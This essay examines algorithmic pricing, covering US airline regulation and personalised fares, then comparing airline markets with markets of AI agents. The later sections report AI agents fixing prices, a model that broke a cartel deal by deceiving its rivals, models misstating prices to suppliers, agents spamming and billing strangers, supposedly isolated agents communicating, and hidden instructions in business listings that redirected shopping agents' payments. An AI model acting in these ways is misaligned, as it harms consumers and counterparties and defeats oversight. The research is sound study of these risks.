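The use of competitors' private data is central to the Justice Department's recent cases on pricing software. In August 2024 it sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, alleging that landlords gave the company confidential data knowing it would use the data to advise their competitors. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop using certain sensitive data. But earlier in 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same hotel-pricing software, partly because the hotels had not agreed to follow its recommendations. Airlines that merely buy the same pricing program would be in a stronger legal position than RealPage's landlords.

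Under 49 U.S.C. 41712, the Department of Transportation can investigate an airline for an unfair method of competition even if the airline has not broken antitrust law, so it does not always need to find an agreement between competitors. Congress modelled this power on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The power also covers reservation companies because, as Modi notes, they count as ticket agents.

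The FTC cannot use section 5 against airlines, only against other companies in the business, such as software suppliers. It can also demand information from airlines for a study under section 6(b), which has its own list of exempt businesses that does not include airlines. But if a study found that an airline had treated customers unfairly, the Department of Transportation would normally have to bring the case.

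### Can state pricing laws reach airlines?

Several states have passed laws on pricing algorithms since 2025, but these laws probably can't control what an airline charges. The Airline Deregulation Act bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", a restriction lawyers call pre-emption.

The Supreme Court has interpreted the phrase broadly. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), it stopped states from using their consumer laws against misleading fare advertisements, even though those laws did not set fares. It added that airlines had no "carte blanche to lie to and deceive customers", because the Department of Transportation could still act. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), it blocked claims under Illinois's consumer-fraud law but let customers sue an airline for breaking its own contract. A passenger might therefore have a case if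 an airline personalised fares after promising in its contract not to.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, is close to the advertising rules that failed in *Morales*. It requires sellers to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data," according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*. Connecticut requires a similar sentence when personal data have increased a price. The rules in *Morales* left airlines free to charge what they liked, so a state might not be able to defend a required notice by arguing that it does too.

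New Jersey's law is even less likely to apply to airlines, because it would directly restrict fares. In July 2026, the state banned businesses from using personal information to charge shoppers different prices for identical products, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Warns Businesses Against Using Personalized Pricing*.

California's law, in force since January 2026, addresses coordination through software that two or more companies use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It applies only when companies use the software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when one coerces another into adopting the recommended price, so it is narrower than the ban on using such software that Modi describes. Airlines have a good defence against this law as well, because in 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the Deregulation Act pre-empted state-law price-fixing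 claims against airlines.

A state that sued the software supplier instead could still face a pre-emption defence, because pre-emption depends on what the law relates to, not only on who the defendant is. The supplier would argue that restricting its recommendations restricts air fares. Courts have not yet tested these arguments for the new laws. States can still sue airlines under federal antitrust law.

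### The dispute over personalised fares

The Department of Transportation considered personalised fares long before the dispute over Delta. In 2013 IATA, the airlines' global trade association, asked the Department to approve the New Distribution Capability, a data standard that lets an airline create a separate offer for each search. Consumer groups and reservation companies objected that airlines would use travellers' personal information to charge some of them more. The Department approved the standard with safeguards in 2014, reasoning that it could not assume every kind of customised pricing would raise fares or harm competition.

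The question came up again when Delta began to expand its use of Fetcherr's pricing software. On 21 July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego, Richard Blumenthal and Mark Warner asked Delta what information the software used. Delta replied ten days later that it had never used, tested or planned a fare product that "targets customers with individualized prices based on personal data". It added that customers could compare fares on its website without signing in.

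Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) argues that this denial depends on what Delta means by personal data. An airline could leave out a traveller's name and email address but still predict what that traveller would pay from approximate location, browser or type of phone, details that remain visible when the traveller is signed out. A search made through the New Distribution Capability can also include a frequent-flyer number, which identifies one person. The brief points out that Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, had told investors the airline would have a price available "to you, the individual".

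The brief identifies a gap in Delta's denial but does not show that Delta personalises fares. Hauenstein may have meant only that Delta would calculate a price for each request. In its letter, Delta also claims more broadly that all customers have access to the same fares and offers, based on criteria such as their route, how early they buy and how long they stay. If that is true, Delta does not price by phone or location either. Outsiders can't confirm the claim from Delta's published fares alone, because an airline could publish one list of fares and still open different fare classes to different people.

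JetBlue added to the suspicion in April 2026, when its X account responded to a customer's complaint about a fare increase by suggesting clearing "cache and cookies" or using a private browsing window, according to a report carried by index.vn. JetBlue then said the post was wrong and that neither cached data nor personal information determined its fares.

Consumer groups took up the case in a letter published by the National Consumers League (2026). The letter also cites fares that reportedly rose from $83 to $850 as Hurricane Milton approached in October 2024. This is weak evidence of personalised pricing, because fares can rise that much for everyone when seats run out. A higher fare on a customer's second search is also weak evidence, since somebody else may have bought the last cheap seat in between. A better test would compare simultaneous searches for the same trip by people with different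 profiles.

The Department of Transportation answered the groups on 1 June. The National Consumers League's *NCL Urges DOT Investigate Airline Pricing* reports that the Department called the issue one of "critical importance" but did not confirm that it was investigating or would investigate.

Chris Sununu, head of the trade group Airlines for America, told a House hearing on 24 June that he would support banning surveillance pricing "100%" (Maharishi, 2026, *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). He also said that none of the group's members used it. If that is true, a ban would cost the airlines little. Even if it isn't, the cost might be small, depending on whether the law covered pricing by device, loyalty status and groups of similar customers as well as by named individual.

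In August 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft enforcement policy on personalised pricing, which it defined as using personal data to set prices according to what an individual seems willing to spend. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency could not ban the practice in all circumstances, but that businesses might break the law if they failed to tell customers how their data affected a price. According to InfoLawGroup, a seller would have to disclose the basis for the personalisation and the types of data it used, which is more than any state requires. But the policy rests largely on section 5 of the FTC Act, which the FTC cannot enforce against airlines.

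The House Oversight Committee (2026) supported the draft. It had opened an inquiry into the subject in March, with letters to Expedia, Booking Holdings and three other companies. Representative Frank Pallone wrote to eight airlines in the same period. His office cited a study in which AI pricing based on consumer information raised an airline's revenue by up to 6 per cent, and said the gain came at consumers' expense. Some of it might have, but an airline can also earn more by selling seats that would have flown empty.

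On 28 October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, United and JetBlue, to explain whether and how they used personal data to set prices. In its previous study, begun in 2024, the FTC had questioned consultancies instead of the businesses that charged the prices, and it now says that it "learned nothing" about actual pricing decisions (Wenk (2026), in *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*). The FTC is now requesting, among other things, the data behind each pricing method and information on any grouping of customers, the role of outside suppliers, and the effects on prices and revenue (Airways, *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue*). Most of the questions cover the period since January 2023.

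The FTC's orders request information and do not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. Delta and JetBlue again denied using personal data to set individual fares. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to reply, so no answer was due before 12 December 2026. The FTC is asking about groups of customers as well as individuals, so the answers could settle much of the argument about definitions.

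### A ban on one practice leaves the other alone

Personalised pricing and coordination between rivals are separate problems. If the two airlines in the earlier fare table agreed to charge everybody $300, a ban on personalised prices would not affect them, because they would not be using anyone's personal data. If one of them had no agreement with its rival but charged one traveller $220 and another $280 for the same seat, because the second had often bought late, antitrust law would probably allow it. Modi cites a 2018 US government statement to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, that personalised pricing was unlikely to break antitrust law unless it was part of a collusive agreement or otherwise harmed the competitive process.

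A ban on personalised fares could make coordination easier, because an airline can spot and match a rival's cut sooner when the rival charges everyone the same fare. Private cuts are harder to spot and match unless airlines share their offers, as the plaintiffs in the 2026 ATPCO suits allege they do. Nobody has measured this effect, and it may be small compared with the ban's benefit to travellers who would otherwise pay more.

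Investigators can look for personalised prices by comparing what different people see at the same moment, but to find coordination they need to know what each airline could learn about its rivals and how its fares responded. The FTC's orders focus on personal data, so even complete answers might not show whether a supplier had used one airline's confidential booking data to advise another.

### Modi's proposal for the Department of Transportation

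Modi proposes that the Department of Transportation supervise pricing software under section 41712, to catch coordination that antitrust law might miss. The Department would publish guidance that calls for investigating software an airline or ticket agent uses to set or recommend fares or fees if a competitor in the same or a related market also uses it, or if its developer does business with such a competitor. Investigators would ask whether the software was likely to use competitors' private data or to have learned from them. They would not have to prove an agreement to raise fares.

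Some airlines would clearly have met the first test. Spirit, which closed in May 2026, competed directly with Frontier, and both used pricing software from Navitaire, which Amadeus owns. Navitaire advertised that its product could match or beat competitors' prices. The competitors' prices it used may all have been public, and Modi does not show that Navitaire gave either airline the other's private data. An investigation could establish whether it did, and the strongest argument for the proposal is that the Department could begin one before anyone had evidence of a conspiracy.

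Modi admits that the public does not know how much illegal sharing takes place. The article's case for urgent action rests partly on the claim that US air fares rose by 25 per cent in 2024, but the official price index for air fares rose by about 8 per cent that year. Neither figure would show that software caused the rise.

The first test would also cover much of the industry, because a few suppliers serve most large airlines. That breadth would be a problem because investigations take a great deal of time and money, as Modi acknowledges. Modi also recognises a risk of discouraging useful software.

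The second test would miss coordination that does not involve private data. As in the earlier examples, fares can settle above the competitive level even when a supplier sells two airlines the same model but keeps their data separate. Investigators would clear that supplier because it had not shared private data. To detect the problem, they would have to test how the software priced seats when a rival changed its fares.

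Modi chose guidance over binding rules because of an unresolved legal dispute over the Department's power to make rules under section 41712. In April 2024 the Department used that section to require airlines to disclose baggage and other fees early in a booking. The airlines sued, and a federal appeals court suspended the rule. In January 2025 three of the court's judges held that the Department had the power to make such rules, but the full court withdrew that decision and reheard the case. In February 2026 the full court struck down the rule because the Department had not let the public comment on an important study. It did not decide whether the Department has the power to make such rules. Since 2024 courts have also owed less deference to an agency's interpretation of its own powers.

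Guidance avoids that dispute, but it doesn't bind airlines, and the Department has failed with it before. In 1998 it proposed to treat some of the large airlines' price cuts against new competitors as unfair, including cuts that gave up more profit than reasonable competition would require. The airlines lobbied and advertised against the policy, and the Department withdrew it. Modi believes a similar defeat is less likely now because both parties are concerned about air fares. Yet in 2025 the Department asked how to reduce its own regulations and dropped a lawsuit against Southwest over chronically late flights. It made no commitments in its June 2026 letter to the consumer groups.

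The other part of the proposal is weaker. Modi wants airlines to report agreements about pricing software under section 41309, which already lets them submit agreements with other carriers for approval. But that section excludes agreements about domestic flights, and an airline's contract with a software company is not an agreement with another carrier. Approval could also protect a harmful arrangement, because the Department can exempt an approved agreement from antitrust law.

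The proposal is worth trying as a way to find out what the software does. The Department would need access to training data, customer contracts and fare recommendations, none of which outsiders can see. The proposal is much less convincing as a way to keep fares competitive, because airlines could pass the test on private data and still charge more than they would under competition.

### India's more direct approach

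India's government is more willing to control the fare itself. It set minimum and maximum domestic fares from May 2020 to August 2022, and under its new rules it will be able to impose temporary caps from 2027. A cap applies whether a high fare results from scarcity, personal data or coordination, so officials don't have to understand the software first. But airlines could still personalise or coordinate fares below the cap, and a minimum fare legally prevents some price competition. The head of India's competition authority has also warned that AI could enable collusion. A cap could limit that collusion but wouldn't help officials detect it.

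## How closely do markets of AI agents resemble airline markets?

An AI agent uses a general AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as email, a web browser or a bank account. The model is usually a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies have begun to use agents to set prices, deal with suppliers and shop on customers' behalf. These markets most resemble an airline route when two or three companies use agents to price similar products repeatedly. An open marketplace where hundreds of agents buy, sell and negotiate is much less similar.

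The table compares the two kinds of market. The last column gives the likely effect of each difference on its own.

| | Airlines | AI agents | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and turnover of participants | A few airlines share a route for years | Anywhere from two to thousands, and a company can replace its agent overnight | Coordination is less likely among many short-lived sellers, because one that cuts its price may never face retaliation |
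| Range of actions | Pricing software sets fares and opens or closes fare classes | Agents can also send messages, make deals and spend money | Coordination is more likely, because agents can divide up customers or products as well as match prices. Joint failures can also spread beyond prices |
| Speed | Fare updates go out as often as hourly | Seconds or minutes per decision | Coordination is more likely, because rivals can match a cut before it pays off. Feedback loops do their damage sooner |
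| Memory | Years of bookings, and staff who remember past fare wars | Whatever records and notes the company keeps for its agent | Coordination is less likely if agents forget who cut prices. Feedback loops run faster, because recent sales count for more |
| Ability to communicate | Staff risk prosecution if they discuss fares with a rival | Agents can negotiate in plain words unless somebody prevents it | Coordination is more likely, because agents can agree on terms in a few messages |
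| Similarity of underlying models | A few software suppliers, but each airline has its own data and analysts | Many rivals may use the same model | Joint failure is more likely, because one flaw affects them all. Coordination is more likely too, because similar agents react alike |
| Human review | Analysts can override the software | Often nobody checks each decision | Feedback loops and joint failures are more likely to go unnoticed. The effect on coordination is unclear, because people led the best-documented airline cases |
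| Who is liable | The airline, an established company with a regulator | Usually the company that uses the agent, perhaps the developer or marketplace too | Coordination is more likely if companies expect to be able to blame the model |

Some of these effects depend on each other. For example, high turnover among agents matters little if the same companies stay in the market and give each new agent the old one's records. Agents built on language models are slower than most pricing software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simulated market took 48 to 72 hours for 1,000 rounds of pricing, or about three to four minutes a round. That is still much faster than hourly fare updates.

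### Two sellers that never exchange a word

The learning programs in the airline simulations trained on at least 1,000 flights, but sellers built on language models may need no practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this by having pairs of GPT-4 agents price competing products for 300 rounds.

The sellers in this study faced the same demand formula as in the airline game with a departure date, but they never ran out of stock. With prices again multiplied by 100 to make dollars, each unit costs the seller $100. In the competitive equilibrium both sellers charge $147, while a single owner of both products would charge $192.

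In each round, an agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for up to the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. It did not know the demand formula or whether its rival was a program, and the two agents could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars.

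Fish and colleagues compared two versions of these instructions, or prompts. Both encouraged the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The "profit prompt" also told it not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" instead allowed risky or aggressive options and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times, and in February 2026 they repeated the profit prompt with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The table shows the results for the last 50 rounds.

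| | Average price | Average profit per seller per round |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | $147 | $2,229 |
| GPT-4 with the undercutting prompt | $169 | $2,862 |
| GPT-4 with the profit prompt | Higher still, sometimes above $192 | Close to $3,375 |
| GPT-5.2 with the profit prompt | $179 | $2,719 |
| Single owner | $192 | $3,375 |

A few runs with very high prices and poor sales probably distort the GPT-5.2 averages, since the median price was only $172 and the median profit was $2,919. The newer model still charged well above the competitive price.

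The wording changed what the agents emphasized more than what they knew. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a lower price than a competitor's usually sells more, it said yes in all 20 trials with either prompt. In a separate experiment, two agents bid against each other for an item worth the same to both. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

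Another variation shows that an instruction's effect can be hard to predict. In theory, sellers that care less about future profit should collude less, because they care less about the profit they would lose to later retaliation. Fish and colleagues tested this by telling some agents that earlier profit was always better than later profit. The average price barely changed, and the agents expressed concern about price wars in their notes 1.8 times as often as before. A regulator reading these prompts would find no instruction to coordinate.

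The agents' notes help explain the high prices. Only 239 of the more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences mattered, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's notes with one of these sentences. This raised the agent's next price by about $4 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the next price by about the same amount.

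The agents punished price cuts much less than their notes suggest. With the profit prompt, a $10 cut by one agent led the other to cut by about $1 in the next round. Under the demand formula, a seller whose rival charges $192 could cut its price to $166 and raise its profit from $3,375 to about $4,100. If the rival reacted at the measured rate, it would eventually lower its price by only about $5, and the cut would still raise the seller's profit. So the agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their rival would not have started. The measured rate comes mostly from ordinary price movements, though, and a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger response.

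The highest prices may not last if companies can choose their own prompts. When Fish and colleagues had an agent given the profit prompt compete against one given the undercutting prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting agent charged less than its rival and earned more. A company that compared its results with its rival's would therefore have a reason to switch to the undercutting prompt. If both switched, judging by the GPT-4 results, prices would fall to around $169, still $22 above the competitive level.

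*Sticky Collusion* (2026) used the same market in a small pilot with a later model, GPT-6-Luna. In three of five markets, both sellers settled near the single owner's price within 23 rounds, and in the other two they stayed above it. Replacing the sellers with fresh copies did not restore competition, because the new agents opened near a price ceiling mentioned in their instructions, which was higher than the single owner's price. Turnover among agents may therefore help customers less than the comparison with airlines suggests. Some of the high prices in this kind of experiment may also come from a number in the prompt rather than from any strategy towards the rival.

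### What happens when agents can email each other

The airlines allegedly bargained through ticket dates and footnotes because they could not legally discuss fares. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the AI testing company Andon Labs, agents can email their competitors. The simulation extends Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a single agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500, and tries to finish with the largest bank balance it can. The agent finds suppliers online, orders stock by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In Arena, the agents' machines share a location. The agents may trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

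Early in 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices in the Arena. That May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one of three competitors to initiate price collusion in its round. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

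Agents readily made agreements with each other and then broke them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 emailed each other under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 per bottled drink. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then charged $2.14. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become cheaper than any rival that kept the agreement.

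Collusion requires rivals to agree on terms, notice cheating and make it unprofitable, as the US government argued in the ATPCO case. Email helps them to agree, but not to detect or deter cheating. The vending agents also knew that the game would end after a year, so they had less reason to protect a reputation than airlines that will meet again on the same routes.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded in a September 2026 round of four Arena games. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. All three new models still deceived suppliers. When Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier what its previous supplier had charged, it understated the prices by about a fifth.

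Four games are a small sample, but they show that agents with a profit goal and access to email don't always form a cartel. It is less clear whether a model that refuses to join cartels will also keep its own prices competitive. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, prices rose even though no agent received a proposal it could have refused.

A second pilot in *Sticky Collusion* tested whether high prices outlast the conditions that produced them. Five sellers that could chat with each other traded with five buyers for 20 simulated hours, while a simulated chief executive pressed the sellers to raise their margins. The researchers then continued each session in four ways: they kept the pressure on, removed it silently, announced that it was over, or removed it and wiped the sellers' memories and chat. In every case the sellers kept the same price for ten more hours. Those without memories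 read the price in the public trade record and matched it. But each seller had only one lot to sell each hour, so none could gain by undercutting, and nothing in the market pushed the price down. The experiment does show that public prices can replace an agent's own memory, much as filed fares let a new airline analyst see what competitors charge.

Agents may also learn, without exchanging messages, to avoid competing with each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which firms run by language models, each with a memory of past rounds, divided several product markets between them without communicating. This resembles Northwest's policy of leaving its rivals' important routes alone. A company also cannot assume that it has prevented communication, since the independent evaluator METR found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other.

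### When customers use agents too

Airlines sell mostly to people, who choose for themselves or ask a travel agent. In a market of AI agents, a program may represent the customer as well as the business. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace*, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. It searched a directory, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for the offer it preferred.

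GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers when a perfect search gave them the three best matches. With an ordinary keyword search, showing an agent 100 results instead of three reduced customers' total benefit by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

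The agents also chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. If real shopping agents behaved like this, a seller would gain little by offering a lower price a few seconds after a rival's offer, and prices could stay high without any coordination between sellers. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, because the businesses in their market did not learn from experience.

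This bias resembles the one that airlines exploited when they owned travel agents' reservation systems. Rules on ranking, like those of 1984, would not fix it, because a business's position in the search results made almost no difference to the strongest models in the simulated marketplace. A regulator would instead have to control the timing of offers, for example by making every agent wait until several offers had arrived.

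If most customers used the same vulnerable model, one message could mislead all of them at once. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses hide false instructions in their descriptions, such as a command to choose that restaurant regardless of other factors. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, this often redirected all payments to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Airlines' systems also shared a weakness in 2020, because they all relied on past bookings, but that weakness was exposed by a pandemic rather than a single message.

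### Do the categories of multi-agent risk fit the airline cases?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of interacting agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

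Miscoordination describes a large US airline whose departments made errors that partly offset each other, so correcting one department alone did not raise revenue. The same could happen to a company whose AI agents divide up a task. Testing and improving each agent separately might not improve the company's overall result, and could even worsen it.

Conflict is harder to apply to a market. A fare war is a failure to cooperate from the airlines' point of view, but customers want it and competition law is meant to encourage it. Code-sharing partners are a better example, because each airline ignored its partner's revenue when it set booking limits, so together they earned slightly less, with no clear benefit to their customers.

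The bargaining that the government alleged in the ATPCO case is collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense. The two airlines that each estimated demand without looking at the other's fare are a less clear case. They could end up at the cartel price of $300, but neither was cooperating with the other or even modelling its behaviour. The distinction affects the remedy, because blocking messages between those two airlines would not lower their fares, whereas making them experiment with fares independently could. For the pairs of GPT-4 agents, nobody has fully established whether they colluded or reached high prices without cooperating. Their notes mention rivals and price wars, which suggests deliberate restraint, but they hardly punished price cuts.

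Several airline failures don't fit any of the three categories. Spiral-down can happen to a single airline that learns from sales data distorted by its own booking limits. Before Hurricane Irma, the pricing systems appear to have worked as designed, and the problem was their objective. In 2020, one shock hit every airline at once. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which cover some of these failures. The factors include feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other and correlated failures among similar systems. Hammond and colleagues deliberately leave out problems that are no worse with many agents than with one. That is reasonable for a report on multi-agent risk, but a company that checked its pricing agents only against this list could miss spiral-down.

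### The case against the comparison

The airline industry may be too unusual to reveal much about AI agents. It has few competitors, and they have known each other for decades. They publish their fares through one database, answer to a transport regulator and keep records that a court can demand. A marketplace of AI agents may have none of these features. Having few competitors and public prices makes coordination easier, so an estimate of the risk based on airlines could be too high for a crowded market. Airline coordination is also easier to catch because of regulation and good records, so the problem could be harder to manage among anonymous agents than the airline evidence suggests.

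An even more serious objection is that people made most of the important decisions. They wrote Northwest's "Golden Rule" memo, matched competitors' fares, cut capacity, and capped fares before Hurricane Irma. If the government was right, they also negotiated through footnotes. The software that most airlines used in those years had no model of competitors and could not have planned any of this. The history of airline coordination is therefore mainly evidence about managers with good information. The evidence about software that acts alone comes largely from mathematics and simulation, and most of it does not depend on facts about airlines.

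AI agents can also communicate in ways that revenue management systems cannot. According to the government, American needed three fare filings and a shared footnote code to tell Delta what it wanted in 1989, and Delta could have misread them. A language model can state an offer, a threat and exceptions in one message. It can also lie about its costs or intentions, as Sol did about its price. Fare filings contain few examples of this kind of bargaining, so they are a poor guide to how often agents would reach agreements or keep them.

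Pricing software also has very few ways to cause harm, because it can only recommend fares or open and close fare classes. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Within 72 hours they had sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431. One agent began sending invoices after email providers blocked its messages. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices. The agents earned no revenue. Airline pricing has no equivalent to this behavior, and a regulator who watched only the agents' prices would have missed all of it.

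Agents with this much freedom are not yet strong competitors either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents choose their own business ideas and try to make a profit in the real world. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few businesses make a profit in their first 77 hours, so these results are weak evidence of how agents would do over a year. But agents that can't yet find customers are not comparable to airlines' systems, which have decades of data about an established product.

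These objections are strongest against predictions about open marketplaces, and much weaker when a company uses an agent only to set prices against the same few rivals each time. Fish and colleagues list Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the companies that have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, so the two kinds of market already overlap. An agent that learns from sales its own prices have influenced, or leaves its rival's price out of its calculations, can make the same mistakes as an airline's system, even if it is skilled with language. Its ability to negotiate and to act outside pricing adds to those risks.

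It is also unclear how far the law on airline collusion would apply to AI agents. US price-fixing law requires an agreement, and two agents that raise prices independently may never make one. A company can't protect itself by asking an agent beforehand whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no, although agents built on GPT-4 had already charged well above competitive prices in their experiments. They quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who said in May 2026 that a company could not claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understood its pricing technology, and that blaming the model did not count as compliance.

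Investigators may have better evidence in cases involving AI agents than they had against the airlines. In the Dallas dispute, the government relied on the few occasions when an employee had written down what a fare filing meant. An agent can produce a written reason for every price it sets, and the experiments in which researchers replaced agents' notes show that these reasons affect prices. But companies would have to keep the notes, and a model's stated reasons can be incomplete or misleading, so investigators would need to compare them with what the agent does when a rival cuts its price.
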